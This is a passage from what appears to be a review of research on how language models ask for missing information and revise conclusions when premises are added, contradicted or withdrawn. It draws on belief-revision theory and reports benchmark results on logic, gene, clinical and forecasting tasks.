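Models that recognised that something was missing also often failed to identify what it was. When they had to choose which facts to request, none picked the exact minimal set more than 40% of the time with k = 2, or more than 20% with k = 3. Telling them the true value of k helped only a little. With k = 2, for example, Gemini 3 Flash improved from 22% to 35%. Difficulty with the logic explains little of this, because most models solved more than 95% of the problems once they had the missing facts.

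(Nearly all of the logic problems had several minimal sufficient sets. To leave a single right answer, the researchers forbade questions that belonged to the alternatives. Choosing a different set as the right one made little difference to later results.)

The main test let models ask one question at a time and answer when they were ready. Huang and colleagues score models on "final sufficiency", meaning whether the information a model has collected settles the question, regardless of its answer. This avoids rewarding lucky guesses. In MediQ, the medical cases mentioned earlier, Qwen3-30B chose the right option 58% to 69% of the time from the partial description alone. MT-InfoSeek also includes each problem in several versions with different correct answers, so a model can't do well by always guessing the most likely one.

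The table gives final sufficiency, in per cent, for logic problems and for one type of gene problem, in which the model predicts whether a particular gene ends up active.

| Model | Logic, k = 1 | Logic, k = 2 | Logic, k = 3 | Questions asked, logic, k = 3 | Genes, k = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100 | 98 | 96 | 4.7 | 52 |
| gpt-oss-120B (high effort) | 98 | 94 | 90 | 5.1 | 5 |
| GPT-5-mini | 98 | 91 | 86 | 5.5 | 34 |
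| Gemini 3 Flash | 95 | 60 | 41 | 2.8 | 23 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92 | 61 | 38 | 3.2 | 91 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | 71 | 49 | 28 | 3.7 | 5 |

Scores fell as more facts were missing. Two of the six models ranked very differently on the two kinds of problem, so success in one area does not guarantee success in another. Gemini 3.1 Pro was second from last on the hardest logic problems but by far the best on the gene problems, while gpt-oss-120B fell from second on the logic problems to joint last on the gene problems. In both areas, the program that supplied the facts chose replies that ruled out as few answers as possible, so a more helpful source would raise the scores.

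The prompt for these problems warned the models that the initial information was insufficient. Removing the warning lowered Qwen3-4B's final sufficiency by 14 points on logic problems and Qwen3-30B's by 14 points on gene problems, but it had no measurable effect on GPT-5-mini on either type of problem.

### Stopping too early

Many of the failures came from stopping too soon. When a logic problem was missing three facts, Gemini 3 Flash asked 2.8 questions on average and had enough information in 41% of cases. It was still right 68% of the time because the answer was always yes or no. A model that answered correctly whenever it had enough information and tossed a coin otherwise would be right about 70% of the time, so anyone looking only at accuracy would miss most of the guessing.

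The arithmetic problems show the same failure in a simpler setting. The original QuestBench problems had become too easy, even with more of their values removed, so Huang and colleagues wrote harder ones with longer chains of calculation and irrelevant quantities. When four values were missing from these, GPT-5-mini asked exactly four questions and always got the right answer. Qwen3-30B asked 1.1 questions on average and was right 20% of the time.

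Stopping too late is also a failure, though a less serious one. In 82% of the logic problems with three missing facts, GPT-5 kept asking questions after it had enough information. MT-InfoSeek does not penalise extra questions, so this did not lower its score. Under the cost rule, each unnecessary question wastes c, which could be a few seconds of the user's time or an invasive medical test.

To test whether models could do better if they kept asking questions, the researchers rejected any answer to a three-fact logic problem until the model had asked three questions of its choice. Final sufficiency rose from 28% to 53% for Qwen3-30B and from 56% to 66% for Qwen3-4B, but hardly changed for GPT-5-mini or gpt-oss-20B. The two Qwen models could evidently find more of the missing facts than they normally did. But they could also tell from the rejections that they needed more information, and a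 real agent would seldom get such a hint.

A bad first question did less harm than stopping early. Huang and colleagues used logic problems with two or three missing facts, and compared cases where a model asked a useful question first with cases where it did so only on its second attempt. Final sufficiency differed by at most 5 points for 12 of the 14 models and by at most 10 for the other two. The comparison includes only cases where the second question was good, so it does not show how often models recover from a bad first one.

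Developers can get some idea of whether an agent will recover by checking whether its reasoning trace names the missing premise. The researchers looked at the facts a model considered asking about before its first question, and measured the share that belonged to the minimal set. When this share was one standard deviation higher, the odds of ending with enough information were about 70% higher. General remarks such as "I need more information" made no difference once the analysis controlled for this share and the problem's difficulty.

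In the logic and gene problems, models often collected more of what they needed by spreading the same number of questions over several turns than by asking them all at once. A model can use each reply to choose its next question. But on the harder arithmetic problems, some weaker models did worse when limited to one question per turn, because they stopped early and guessed.

### Asking in the right order

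In the animal game, the order of the questions affects only how many the player needs, but in medicine an early finding can determine which later questions are relevant. For a patient with pelvic pain, the next examination depends on whether the pain is acute or chronic. Huang and colleagues built problems from 59 diagnostic decision trees and hid the last one to four findings on the path to a recommendation.

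With three findings hidden, GPT-5-mini chose the right recommendation in 82% of the cases where it asked for all three in the right order and 62% of the cases where it asked for them in a different order. When it obtained only some of them, the figures were 53% and 26%.

Huang and colleagues conclude that asking in the wrong order lowers accuracy even when a model obtains everything it needs, but the order may not be the cause. Once a model has all three findings, it has the same information whatever order they came in. A model with medical knowledge of the correct procedure is more likely both to ask in the right order and to choose the right recommendation, so that knowledge could explain the difference in accuracy.

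A further test supports this explanation. When the prompt included all 59 decision trees, GPT-5-mini's accuracy on these problems rose from 56% to 88%. When it obtained all three findings, it was right in 98% of cases if it had asked for them in the correct order and 93% if it had not, although the second group had only 15 cases. Order matters more directly when each question has a cost, because asking in the wrong order can mean paying for a test that an earlier answer would have ruled out.

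### Using the answers

In the game of 20 questions, models write their own questions, so there is no list of missing variables to choose from. One can instead score a question by how much it is expected to reduce uncertainty. This expected information gain is the current entropy minus the average entropy after the reply. Suppose there are 16 equally likely objects, so the uncertainty is 4 bits. A question that is true of eight of them removes 1 bit, the most that a yes-or-no answer can provide. "Is it a penguin?" removes only about 0.34 bits on average, because the answer is probably no, which would rule out only one object.

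Models that asked better questions tended to guess correctly more often, but good questions did not guarantee a correct guess. On a set of common animals, places, foods and objects, each question from Gemini 3 Flash could be expected to remove about 18% of the remaining uncertainty, and each question from Qwen3-30B about 17%. Yet Gemini 3 Flash identified the item in 48% of games and Qwen3-30B in 28%. GPT-5, the best model on this set, identified it in 54%.

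To test how well models use answers separately from how well they ask questions, Huang and colleagues gave several models the same completed list of questions and answers and asked each to name the object. Stronger models named it more reliably. Some failures therefore happened after a model had obtained useful answers.

Most models narrowed the possibilities quickly at first but then had trouble distinguishing the few similar objects that remained. Others did not use earlier answers consistently. In one game, the answers to Qwen3-4B's questions established that the object was something like a bear, but the model went back to candidates that those answers had ruled out, and its final guess was wrong.

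## Revising a conclusion when a new premise arrives

An agent that obtains a missing premise must still revise its conclusion as much as the premise requires and no more. The same applies when a new premise conflicts with an answer the agent has already given. Most of the experiments concern this second case.

### Rules with exceptions

Wilie, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2024), in *Belief Revision*, use the standard example of a bird named Tweety. Someone who knows that Tweety is a bird, and that birds usually fly, concludes that Tweety flies. If they then learn that Tweety is a penguin, they drop this conclusion but still believe that Tweety is a bird and that birds usually fly.

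If the premise had been "all birds fly", the conclusion would have followed deductively, and no further premise could have overturned it. The facts that Tweety is a penguin and that penguins cannot fly would have contradicted the earlier premises, and the reasoner would have had to give one up. "Birds usually fly" avoids the contradiction because it allows exceptions.

Reiter, who named the closed-world assumption, published a logic for such rules in 1980. A default rule has a condition, a consistency check and a conclusion. For example, if x is a bird, and nothing known implies that x cannot fly, the reasoner concludes that x flies. A new premise can make the check fail, so the reasoner has to repeat the check whenever one arrives.

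Two default rules can also conflict. Birds usually fly and penguins usually don't, but every penguin is a bird, so the rule about penguins is more specific and normally takes precedence. Sometimes neither rule is more specific. If Quakers are usually pacifists and Republicans usually are not, a cautious reasoner draws no conclusion about whether Richard Nixon, who was both, was a pacifist. If the reasoner had known only that Nixon was a Quaker, it would have concluded that he was a pacifist, then withdrawn that conclusion on learning that he was also a Republican.

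### Giving up no more than necessary

In 1985 Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson set out formal requirements for rational belief revision, now called AGM after the authors' initials. The main ones are to accept the new premise, to end up with consistent beliefs, and to give up no more of the old beliefs than necessary. If the new premise is compatible with everything already believed, the reasoner adds it and works out what follows.

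Suppose a dog's owner believes the dose is 5 mg per kilogram and the dog weighs 12 kg, and so expects to give 60 mg. The vet then says the right dose for this dog is 48 mg. The owner cannot accept this and keep both earlier beliefs. If the rate is right, the dog weighs 48 / 5 = 9.6 kg. If the weight is right, the rate is 48 / 12 = 4 mg per kilogram. The owner needs to give up only one belief, but the AGM requirements do not determine which one, so the owner also needs to know which has better support. If the owner weighed the dog this morning but is recalling the rate from memory, the owner should give up the rate. An agent that cannot tell which belief is weaker can at least report that one of them is wrong.

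Bayesian conditionalisation is the corresponding rule for probabilities. After learning E, the new probability of H is the old probability of H given E:

P(H | E) = P(H and E) / P(E).

Suppose a sanctuary has 100 birds, of which 90 can fly. Twenty of the birds can swim, including 12 ducks that can fly and 8 penguins that can't. If Tweety is picked at random from the 100, the chance that Tweety can fly is 90%. Learning that Tweety can swim lowers the chance to 12/20, or 60%, and learning that Tweety is a penguin lowers it to zero.

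Conditionalisation cannot lower a probability of 1. If H is certain, P(H and E) equals P(E), so P(H given E) is 1 whatever E is. An owner who was certain that the dog weighs 12 kg could therefore never correct that weight by conditionalising, whereas AGM revision is designed for such corrections. However, AGM revision accepts every new premise in full, while a Bayesian can give more weight to a vet's word than to a stranger's.

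### New facts and new situations

In their simplest forms, both theories assume that the situation stays the same while the reasoner learns about it. Suppose exactly one of two kennel lights, A and B, is on. If the reasoner sees that A is on, it can conclude that B is off. But if it learns only that a timer turns A on at six o'clock if A is off, B could be on or off afterwards, because the timer may have changed which lights are on.

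A dog that weighed 12 kg in March and weighs 14 kg in June now needs 70 mg of a drug dosed at 5 mg per kg. The March dose of 60 mg was right if the dog has grown since then, but wrong if the March reading was faulty. An agent needs to know which happened before it corrects the March record.

The effect of a new premise also depends on whether the question was settled beforehand.

| Change | Earlier premises | New premise | Conclusion |
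|---|---|---|---|
| Open to settled | The dose is 5 mg per kilogram | The dog weighs 12 kg | "5w mg" becomes "60 mg" |
| Settled to reversed | Tweety is a bird, and birds usually fly | Tweety is a penguin | "Flies" becomes "does not fly" |
| Settled to open | Nixon was a Quaker, and Quakers are usually pacifists | Nixon was a Republican, and Republicans usually are not | "Pacifist" becomes "unknown" |

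Withdrawing a premise can also reopen a question. But as *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?* (2026) points out, withdrawing a premise is not the same as claiming it is false, and the remaining evidence may still support the answer.

### Belief-R and the library

Belief-R, the dataset that Wilie and colleagues built in 2024, is based on a 1989 experiment by the psychologist Ruth Byrne. People read that a woman will study late in the library if she has an essay to finish, and that she has one. They conclude that she will study late. If they also read that she will study late if the library stays open, many withdraw the conclusion, because the library might be closed. If they read instead that she will study late if she has textbooks to read, they keep it, because having textbooks to read is just another reason to go. Psychologists call this the suppression task, because the premise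 about the library staying open suppresses an inference people would otherwise make.

Belief-R has 1,744 questions with a third premise of this kind. In 1,074 of them the right answer changes to "may or may not", and in the other 670 it stays the same. GPT-4 models wrote the premises from a collection of everyday causes and effects, and several people voted on whether each added premise was a further requirement or an alternative reason.

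Wilie and colleagues tested about 30 models, including GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Sonnet, which are now several generations old. The models generally failed to revise their conclusions when they should have. Those that revised more often when necessary also tended to drop conclusions that still held, and better prompting methods helped little.

The wording of the questions weakens this result, because they ask what "necessarily" follows if the premises are true. If she always studies late when she has an essay, and she has one, then she will study late whatever the third premise is. A model that keeps its conclusion is making a valid deduction, but Belief-R marks it as wrong. The expected answer depends on reading the rule about essays as a default with unstated conditions, as most people do. The trade-off could arise in the same way, since a model will never revise if it reads every "if" strictly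 and will revise too often if it reads every "if" loosely.

### DeReLab

*DeReLab* (Sadhu, Shahad and Marino, August 2026) generates new test conversations on demand and calculates the right answer after every turn. Some conversations test default reasoning, with a chain of rules about what objects are generally like. Others test inheritance, in which members of a category share its properties unless something blocks them. The objects have invented names such as "Zibber", so models cannot answer from memory. In a check with seven models, using real names changed accuracy on default reasoning by less than five points.

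Each conversation starts with some rules and facts, then adds one fact at a time. After each addition, the model has to say whether the information supports a hypothesis, answering "yes", "no" or "unknown". In default reasoning, it also has to judge whether the latest fact strengthened the hypothesis, weakened it or had no effect. A program finds the right answers by tracing the rules. It lets specific information override general information, and returns "unknown" when two equally specific lines of reasoning conflict. The main test has 900 conversations and 18,390 questions.

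Sadhu and colleagues took turns where a model's previous answer was "yes" and compared accuracy after a confirming update, which supports the hypothesis, with accuracy after a defeating one, which should change the answer to "no". The table gives the results in per cent for nine models, one of them tested with and without extended thinking. "First answer kept" is the share of hypotheses for which the model wrongly ended with its original answer, counting only hypotheses whose right answer changed between the first turn and the last.

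| Model | Confirming, default | Defeating, default | Defeating, labelled "weakening" | First answer kept, default | Defeating, inheritance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 97.0 | 3.5 | 64.3 | 43.3 | 71.2 |
| GPT-5-mini | 87.1 | 20.3 | 95.4 | 2.0 | 99.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 97.6 | 30.7 | 80.3 | 48.3 | 62.3 |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking | 88.1 | 87.3 | 70.8 | 3.2 | 90.8 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 99.4 | 90.7 | 97.0 | 4.7 | 68.6 |
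| Gemma 4 26B-A4B | 95.4 | 96.1 | 73.2 | 3.5 | 66.4 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 95.0 | 86.8 | 88.7 | 12.2 | 67.5 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 97.8 | 38.1 | 0.0 | 39.6 | 41.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 69.7 | 14.9 | 85.1 | 18.9 | 53.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 77.3 | 54.9 | 66.5 | 11.9 | 25.5 |

GPT-5.1 did worst on defeating updates in default reasoning, answering only 3.5% correctly. GPT-5-mini labelled 95.4% of these updates as weakening the conclusion but revised its answer correctly for only 20.3%. Sadhu and colleagues describe this as knowing without acting on it. Models in earlier sections similarly detected a missing premise but answered anyway.

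Extended thinking reduced the gap between Qwen3-32B's accuracy on confirming and defeating updates from 0.670 to 0.008. Most of the reduction came from better answers to defeating updates, but about a seventh came from worse answers to confirming ones.

Sadhu and colleagues describe the gap as confirmation bias, the tendency to accept evidence that fits an existing belief and resist evidence that does not. But the gap could also come from a preference for "yes", because a model that always answered "yes" would get every confirming update right and every defeating one wrong. A fairer test would also include turns where the model had answered "no" and the new fact supported "yes", but the analysis excludes them.

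The turns most relevant to an agent that has just obtained a missing premise are those where the model's previous answer was "unknown". DeReLab has a separate category for these turns, but Sadhu and colleagues report only how many there were for two models (1,693 for Llama 3.1 70B and 875 for Llama 3.1 8B), not how often the models were right. The closest evidence comes from Huang and colleagues' logic problems, most of which models could solve once they had the missing facts. This suggests that moving from "unknown" to a definite answer is the easier change, though DeReLab's long conversations could make it harder.

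### How much the wording explains

The default-reasoning prompt offers the answers "no" and "unknown" without explaining when to use each. If the Zibber is a tool, tools are generally made of titanium, and titanium objects are generally shiny, then the Zibber is probably shiny. Learning that the Zibber is not made of titanium removes the only reason for thinking it shiny, but steel can be shiny too, so "unknown" is a sensible answer. Sadhu and colleagues, however, describe the correct change after a defeating update as "yes" to "no".

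GPT-5-mini probably answered "unknown" in many such cases. It hardly ever ended with its first answer when the right answer had changed, yet it was wrong after four-fifths of the defeating updates. This could happen if it usually switched from "yes" to "unknown" instead of "no". Its low score would then reflect a disagreement about labels and would conflict little with its judgement that the updates weakened the hypothesis. In inheritance conversations, where the prompt tells models to answer "no" when something explicitly blocks the property, GPT-5-mini was right after 99.7% of defeating updates. Those conversations are also simpler, so the clearer prompt may not be the only reason.

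The wording explains less of GPT-5.1's result. That model often kept its first answer, and it still missed more than a quarter of the defeating updates in inheritance. Gemma 4 31B got 90.7% right under the same default-reasoning prompt, so the intended reading is not hard to find. But every model had to reply with a single word, and GPT-5.1 ran without extended reasoning, so its 3.5% is a poor guide to how it would perform if it could reason before answering.

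The order of the two questions also affects the results. Models normally answered whether the information supported the hypothesis before judging the effect of the latest fact. When Sadhu and colleagues reversed this order for six models, the share of defeating updates that Gemma 4 31B labelled as weakening fell from 97.0% to 26.4%, and the share for Qwen3-32B without thinking fell from 80.3% to 41.4%. A model that has just changed its answer from "yes" to "no" can easily infer that the latest fact weakened the hypothesis, so the original labels overstated how well these models could judge the fact's effect without relying on their earlier answer.

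The gap between confirming and defeating updates stayed about the same for Gemma 4 31B and grew for the other five models, for example from 0.670 to 0.816 for Qwen3-32B and from almost zero to 0.259 for Gemma 4 26B-A4B. Labels for confirming updates also got worse in five of the six models. Models that cannot write out their reasoning may be using the answer to one question as a working step for the next. GPT-5-mini and Llama 3.1 70B, which had the widest gaps between labels and answers, were not among the six.

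### ArgGYM and the rest of the conclusions

A new premise can affect many conclusions at once. *ArgGYM* (Deveci, Tan Çalık and colleagues, 2026) tests this with formal arguments, which premises can attack in three ways. One example is the argument that Tweety flies because it is a bird and birds usually fly. If Tweety turns out to be a bat, the premise that it is a bird is false. If Tweety is a penguin, there is an opposing argument, and only in this case is there a reason to conclude that Tweety cannot fly. If Tweety is a patient in a bird hospital, where the usual rule is unreliable, the step from "bird" to "flies" fails, but Tweety may still be able to fly. A further premise can defeat the attack and restore the conclusion, for example if the hospital's records show that Tweety flew this morning.

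In one of the twelve tasks, the model receives a set of premises, rules and claims, then an update. It must identify every claim whose status changes and give the new status. This comes close to the AGM ideal, since the model must change whatever depends on the update and nothing else. In other tasks, the model determines the status of claims without an update, or proposes new premises that would defeat or restore a claim.

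Deveci and colleagues tested 18 models, not including Claude or OpenAI's commercial models, on 1,440 problems and gave credit only for completely correct answers. Gemini 3.8 Flash did best, scoring 82.4% at high reasoning effort and 61.5% at low effort. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 45.0%. Partly correct answers were common. When asked for the status of several claims, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 89.7% with partial credit but got everything right in only 34.2% of problems. An agent that performs this way could revise most of a long analysis correctly and still leave a few conclusions that no longer follow.

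Training on such problems improved some skills more than others. After reinforcement learning, the small model Qwen3.5-4B solved 53.3% of new ArgGYM problems, up from 20.4%. Its success rate rose from 24.4% to 80.0% on tasks that ask for premises to change a claim's status, but only from 16.4% to 26.6% on tasks that ask for an analysis of existing arguments. On Belief-R, the model almost never revised its conclusions, and its score stayed at about 50%. That score averages results on questions that need revision and questions that don't, so a model that never revises scores about 50%. Since the training problems distinguish strict rules from defeasible ones, the model may have interpreted Belief-R's "necessarily" literally.

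### Patients whose condition changes

Researchers can use medical records to test revision in situations that actually change. *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment* (Zeng and Zhang, 2026) used the records of 2,000 intensive-care patients. At six-hour intervals in the records, models estimated the chance that a patient would need mechanical ventilation within the next 24 hours. They made each estimate twice, once from the current measurements alone and once with their previous estimate in view.

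Showing the previous estimate to the eight models tested (4 to 32 billion parameters) raised the average error of every one, by 0.4 to 3.6 percentage points. For Qwen3-8B, it made the new estimate less accurate in 46% of cases and more accurate in 30%. Qwen3-8B was barely better than chance at the task to begin with (AUROC 0.545).

Zeng and Zhang then kept the measurements fixed and changed only the previous estimate they showed to Qwen3-8B. Raising it from 10% to 90% raised the new estimate by 26 points on average. Some influence is reasonable, because an earlier estimate could reflect older records that the model can no longer see, and the model could not know that these estimates were invented. But the average error was 59 points when the invented estimate pointed the wrong way, compared with 33 when it pointed the right way.

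The model also reacted more to bad news than to good news. Strong evidence that a patient's breathing had worsened raised the estimate by 45 points, while matching evidence of improvement lowered it by 26. Part of the difference arose because low estimates have more room to rise than to fall, but with moderate and strong evidence, some remained after Zeng and Zhang adjusted for this. The remaining difference may not be a mistake, because equal changes in a measurement need not be equally informative, and the study has no independent figure for how far each estimate should have moved.

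Warning the model that the previous estimate might be wrong or out of date reduced that estimate's influence by only 1.3 points and slightly increased the average error. Zeng and Zhang got better results by using the estimate made with history only when the patient's measurements had clearly moved in the same direction. But only 5.6% of the estimates met this condition, and the method was no more accurate overall than ignoring the previous estimate. The simplest remedy for a developer is to have the harness leave out the previous estimate and include the measurements behind it.

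Diagnoses can also stay wrong because the model never asked for the fact that would have changed them. Ling (2026) found this for many wrong diagnoses in *From Hindsight to Foresight*, after adding single facts to cases that DeepSeek V3.2 had misdiagnosed. The model had already ranked the facts in each complete case by usefulness, without seeing the correct diagnosis. Adding the top-ranked fact corrected the diagnosis 39 percentage points more often than adding a comparison fact from the same case, and the third-ranked fact did so 10 points more often. Ling obtained each diagnosis in a fresh session, without showing the model its earlier one, and the comparison covers only 33 cases.

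*Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (2026) tracked diagnoses over successive rounds of data. Of 323 first diagnoses that were wrong or only partly correct, 66% were still not fully correct in the final round. Of 307 that were correct at first, 51% got worse. The study attributes this to anchoring on the first diagnosis, but most of the diagnoses that got worse were still partly correct. The models often had the right disease but failed to name the subtype that later results showed, so they needed to make the diagnosis more specific rather than abandon it.

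Asking a model for a diagnosis later can also help. *Benchmarking Multi-turn Medical Diagnosis* (2026) presents each of 1,035 cases piece by piece, and delaying the question raised the accuracy of a model's first diagnosis by up to 62.6%. Much of that gain is unsurprising, because the model has seen more of the case by then.

### How far a probability should move

Most everyday evidence shifts a probability without settling the question. In an example from *Hearsay or Fact?* (Jhang, 2026), wet ground and people with umbrellas suggest that it has rained, and news of a water-splashing festival nearby makes rain less likely. Jhang gave models a scene and a hypothesis, then one sentence that human annotators had marked as strengthening or weakening the hypothesis. On average, the probability estimates of all 15 model configurations, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, moved in the right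 direction, by 16 to 29 points. For 13 of them, the estimates moved 2 to 9 points less when the sentence began "Someone said that", as expected for hearsay.

These recent models therefore respond to contrary evidence, at least when each estimate comes from a separate session in which the model has given no earlier answer. The annotators recorded only the direction of change, so Jhang draws no conclusion about whether the estimates moved far enough.

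Forecasting studies can compare the size of a model's revision with a benchmark, but their results differ on whether models revise too little or too much. *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?* (2025) found that models often moved in the right direction after reading news, but by much less than human forecasters did. In *Debiasing LLMs by Fine-tuning* (2026), Qwen3-32B predicted the next values in a series of numbers over 40 rounds and overreacted to the most recent values. Models choosing biochemical experiments also overreacted to new data in *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026), although that study used another model to estimate their beliefs from their reasoning traces. A developer who assumes that models always revise too little, and tells them to give new evidence more weight, could make such overreactions worse.

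Another approach is to calculate the revised probability outside the model. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) describes an agent that keeps a written summary of its evidence along with a probability. In one version, the model estimates only how likely each new piece of evidence would be if the event were going to happen and if it were not, and the agent then applies Bayes' rule to get the new probability. If the odds start even and a news report is three times as likely if the event is going to happen as if it is not, the odds become 3 to 1, or 75%. A second report that only repeats the first should change nothing, but counting it as independent evidence would raise the odds to 9 to 1, or 90%. To avoid this, the model has to judge how likely the second report is given the first, so the agent includes the earlier evidence whenever it asks the model for an estimate.

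## Keeping a conclusion that still has support

An agent can lose a premise when a user takes back a statement, a document turns out to be out of date, or a tool reports that an earlier reading was faulty. The agent then has to drop any conclusion that depended on that premise alone and keep those that still have other support.

### Withdrawing a premise and denying it

Suppose a dog weighs 12 kg on its owner's bathroom scale and weighed the same at the clinic that morning. At 5 mg per kilogram, the dose is 60 mg. If the owner finds that the bathroom scale is broken, they should withdraw its reading, but the clinic's reading still supports 12 kg, so the dose stays at 60 mg. Even if the bathroom scale had been the only source, the fault would not show that 12 kg is wrong, because a broken scale can be right by accident.

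Withdrawing a premise Q only removes Q from the list of premises, but denying Q adds "not Q", which produces a contradiction if Q is still on the list. If the vet says that the dog certainly does not weigh 12 kg, and the owner believes it, the owner has to drop the 60 mg dose despite the two readings.

AGM theory has separate rules for contraction, which means giving up a belief without accepting its opposite. Contraction can require removing more than one belief. To stop believing that the dog weighs 12 kg, the owner has to set aside both readings, since either one is enough to support that belief.

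The AGM requirements do not include a record of why a reasoner holds a belief. Someone might believe that Tweety flies, with "Tweety is a bird" as their only reason. If they have to withdraw that reason, the rule about giving up as little as possible would allow them to go on believing that Tweety flies, since this contradicts nothing else they believe. They need a record of reasons to see that the belief has lost its only support.

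### Truth maintenance

In 1979 the computer scientist Jon Doyle described the truth maintenance system, a program that records the justifications for another program's conclusions. Each justification lists the beliefs that a conclusion rests on, and a conclusion can have more than one justification. A belief is "in" if at least one of its justifications holds, and "out" if none does.

| Belief | Justifications |
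|---|---|
| The dog weighs 12 kg | The bathroom reading, or the clinic reading |
| The dose is 60 mg | The dog weighs 12 kg, and the rate is 5 mg per kilogram |
| One 50 mg tablet is too little | The dose is 60 mg |

When the owner withdraws the bathroom reading, the system checks the beliefs that depend on it. The clinic reading still supports the weight, so the weight stays in and nothing further down the table needs to change. If the owner also withdraws the clinic reading, the weight goes out, and so do the dose and the conclusion about the tablet, which depend on it. The rate of 5 mg per kilogram is unaffected.

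A justification can also require some belief to be out. "Tweety flies" could rest on "Tweety is a bird" being in and "Tweety is a penguin" being out. Learning that Tweety is a penguin removes the conclusion, and withdrawing that premise restores it.

Beliefs cannot justify each other in a circle. Once both readings are gone, Doyle's system does not let the 60 mg dose support the conclusion that the dog weighs 12 kg (60 / 5 = 12), because the dose was itself calculated from the weight.

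Researchers have recently applied the idea to language-model agents. *PACMI* (2026) describes a truth maintenance system for memories written in ordinary language. It keeps records that are no longer valid because they still correctly answer questions about the past, such as what the bathroom scale showed. *Grounded Continuation* (2026) proves that, in its system, withdrawing a premise removes the arguments recorded as depending on it and leaves every other argument in place. In *Memories That Outlive Their Reasons* (2026), an agent that recorded what each verdict rested on was nearly as safe as one that rechecked everything, and it made 37% fewer checks in the main setting. All of this depends on the agent recording its reasons correctly.

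A language model has no such record unless the harness supplies one. After a sentence is withdrawn, the model's context still contains that sentence, the model's earlier answer and the withdrawal message. The model has to work out which text the message refers to, ignore that text, and reason again from what remains. Li and colleagues concluded from their coin-toss experiments that models hold an answer without the evidence behind it, and work out its weight each time from the text they reread. If that text includes the model's earlier answer of "60 mg", the model could treat it as evidence for 60 mg, which is the circular argument that Doyle's system blocks.

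### What models do when support disappears

In *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?*, Park, Lim and Choi tested ten open-weight models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, from the Qwen3, Gemma 3, Llama 3.1, Mistral and OLMo families. Each model first answered a question from a set of premises. The researchers then withdrew one or more premises and repeated the question, with the whole conversation still in context.

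In the simplest task, the model picks one of three candidates. The rule is to choose the candidate who has priority or, if nobody does, the one with the highest score. A scores 7, B scores 9, C scores 5, and B has priority, so the answer is B. A later message withdraws "B has priority", but B is still the answer because it has the highest score. In the matching version, A and B swap scores, so the answer changes to A after the withdrawal. A model can't get both versions right by always repeating its first answer or by always abandoning B.

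The other tasks use logic problems from FOLIO and ProofWriter, and bAbI stories in which people move from room to room. The table gives average accuracy in per cent. Models either answered directly or wrote a brief reason first.

| Task | Before withdrawal | Should stay, direct | Should stay, with reason | Should change, direct | Should change, with reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 100.0 | 46.7 | 74.5 | 93.1 | 91.8 |
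| FOLIO | 63.1 | 30.9 | 53.5 | 81.3 | 80.9 |
| ProofWriter | 52.7 | 28.6 | 41.2 | 42.3 | 58.4 |
| bAbI | 76.1 | 64.5 | 79.8 | 56.4 | 80.1 |

On the candidate task, the models differed so much that the average describes few of them. When answering directly, OLMo 3 7B kept the right candidate in 0.2% of cases and Qwen3-32B in 97.8%. Qwen3-14B rose from 17.1% to 97.5% when it wrote a reason. With a reason, seven of the ten models scored at least 86%, while OLMo 2 7B and Mistral 7B lowered the average by staying below 14%. Most of these models therefore have little difficulty with a problem this simple once they can reason in writing. The difficulty remains on the logic problems, where Qwen3-32B, even with a reason, was right in 62.6% of the FOLIO cases where the answer should stay, compared with 95.2% of those where it should change.

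The models' written reasons show some of their mistakes. In one case, which the researchers picked because so many models failed it, candidate S lost priority but still had the top score of 837. Gemma 3 12B and 27B both chose X for having "the highest score at 774". They had dropped S from the comparison, although it had lost only its priority. In a ProofWriter case, Qwen3-32B correctly wrote that a statement could no longer be derived, but then answered "false" instead of "unknown", confusing a lack of support for the statement with a reason to deny it.

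In both logic sets, the right answer is never "unknown" before the withdrawal and is always "unknown" when it should change. A model that leans towards "unknown" will therefore score poorly on keeping answers and well on changing them. On FOLIO, Qwen3-4B was right 41.4% of the time before any withdrawal and 91.0% of the time after one that removed the support, which looks more like a habit of answering "unknown" than skill at revision. The FOLIO results are also limited because the 500 test cases are variations on only 24 originals.

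The cases where the answer should stay the same also test different abilities. Candidate B stays the right choice for a new reason, but in other tasks the withdrawn premise may never have mattered. In one bAbI example, Mary moves to the kitchen and then to the garden. If the kitchen report is withdrawn, she is still in the garden, and a model only has to repeat its answer. If the garden report is withdrawn instead, the model has to use the earlier report to place her in the kitchen. This may be why direct answers on bAbI had more errors when the answer should change, the opposite of the pattern on the other tasks.

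### Attempts to fix the problem

Park and colleagues told five of the models to reconsider their answers. One instruction was to use the remaining evidence and "Keep the previous answer if it is still supported." When the models answered directly, these instructions raised accuracy on answers that should stay from 41.9% to 45.2%, averaged over the four tasks. Accuracy rose by 8.6 points on the candidate task but fell by 0.8 points on FOLIO. General advice to be careful and accurate raised accuracy by 1.4 points. Letting the same models write a brief reason, with no special instruction, raised it to 68.6%.

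The researchers also looked for the source of the errors by blocking attention, which lets a model draw on earlier text. They stopped the last position in the prompt from attending to the original evidence, to the model's earlier answer, or to both. If the earlier answer were misleading the models, hiding it should help. On candidates who should stay, hiding it raised average accuracy by only 0.9 points, while hiding the evidence lowered it by 12.3. But the effect of hiding the earlier answer varied by model, raising Qwen3-4B's accuracy by 22.2 points and lowering Gemma 3 4B's by 17.9. On FOLIO, hiding either the answer or the evidence made little difference on average. Information can also reach the last position through the text in between, so these results don't establish how the models used the evidence or the earlier answer.

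Fine-tuning (further training on examples) worked much better. Park and colleagues trained a separate add-on for each task on each of five models, using the correct answers after withdrawal. The table gives the average change in direct accuracy, in percentage points. "Transfer" means that the model was trained only on the candidate task.

| Test | Should stay, same task | Should change, same task | Should stay, transfer | Should change, transfer |
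|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates | +44.5 | +9.2 | – | – |
| FOLIO | +36.1 | +2.3 | +6.0 | −3.6 |
| ProofWriter | +53.2 | +33.7 | +2.0 | +2.6 |
| bAbI | +31.5 | +44.7 | +5.8 | +5.1 |

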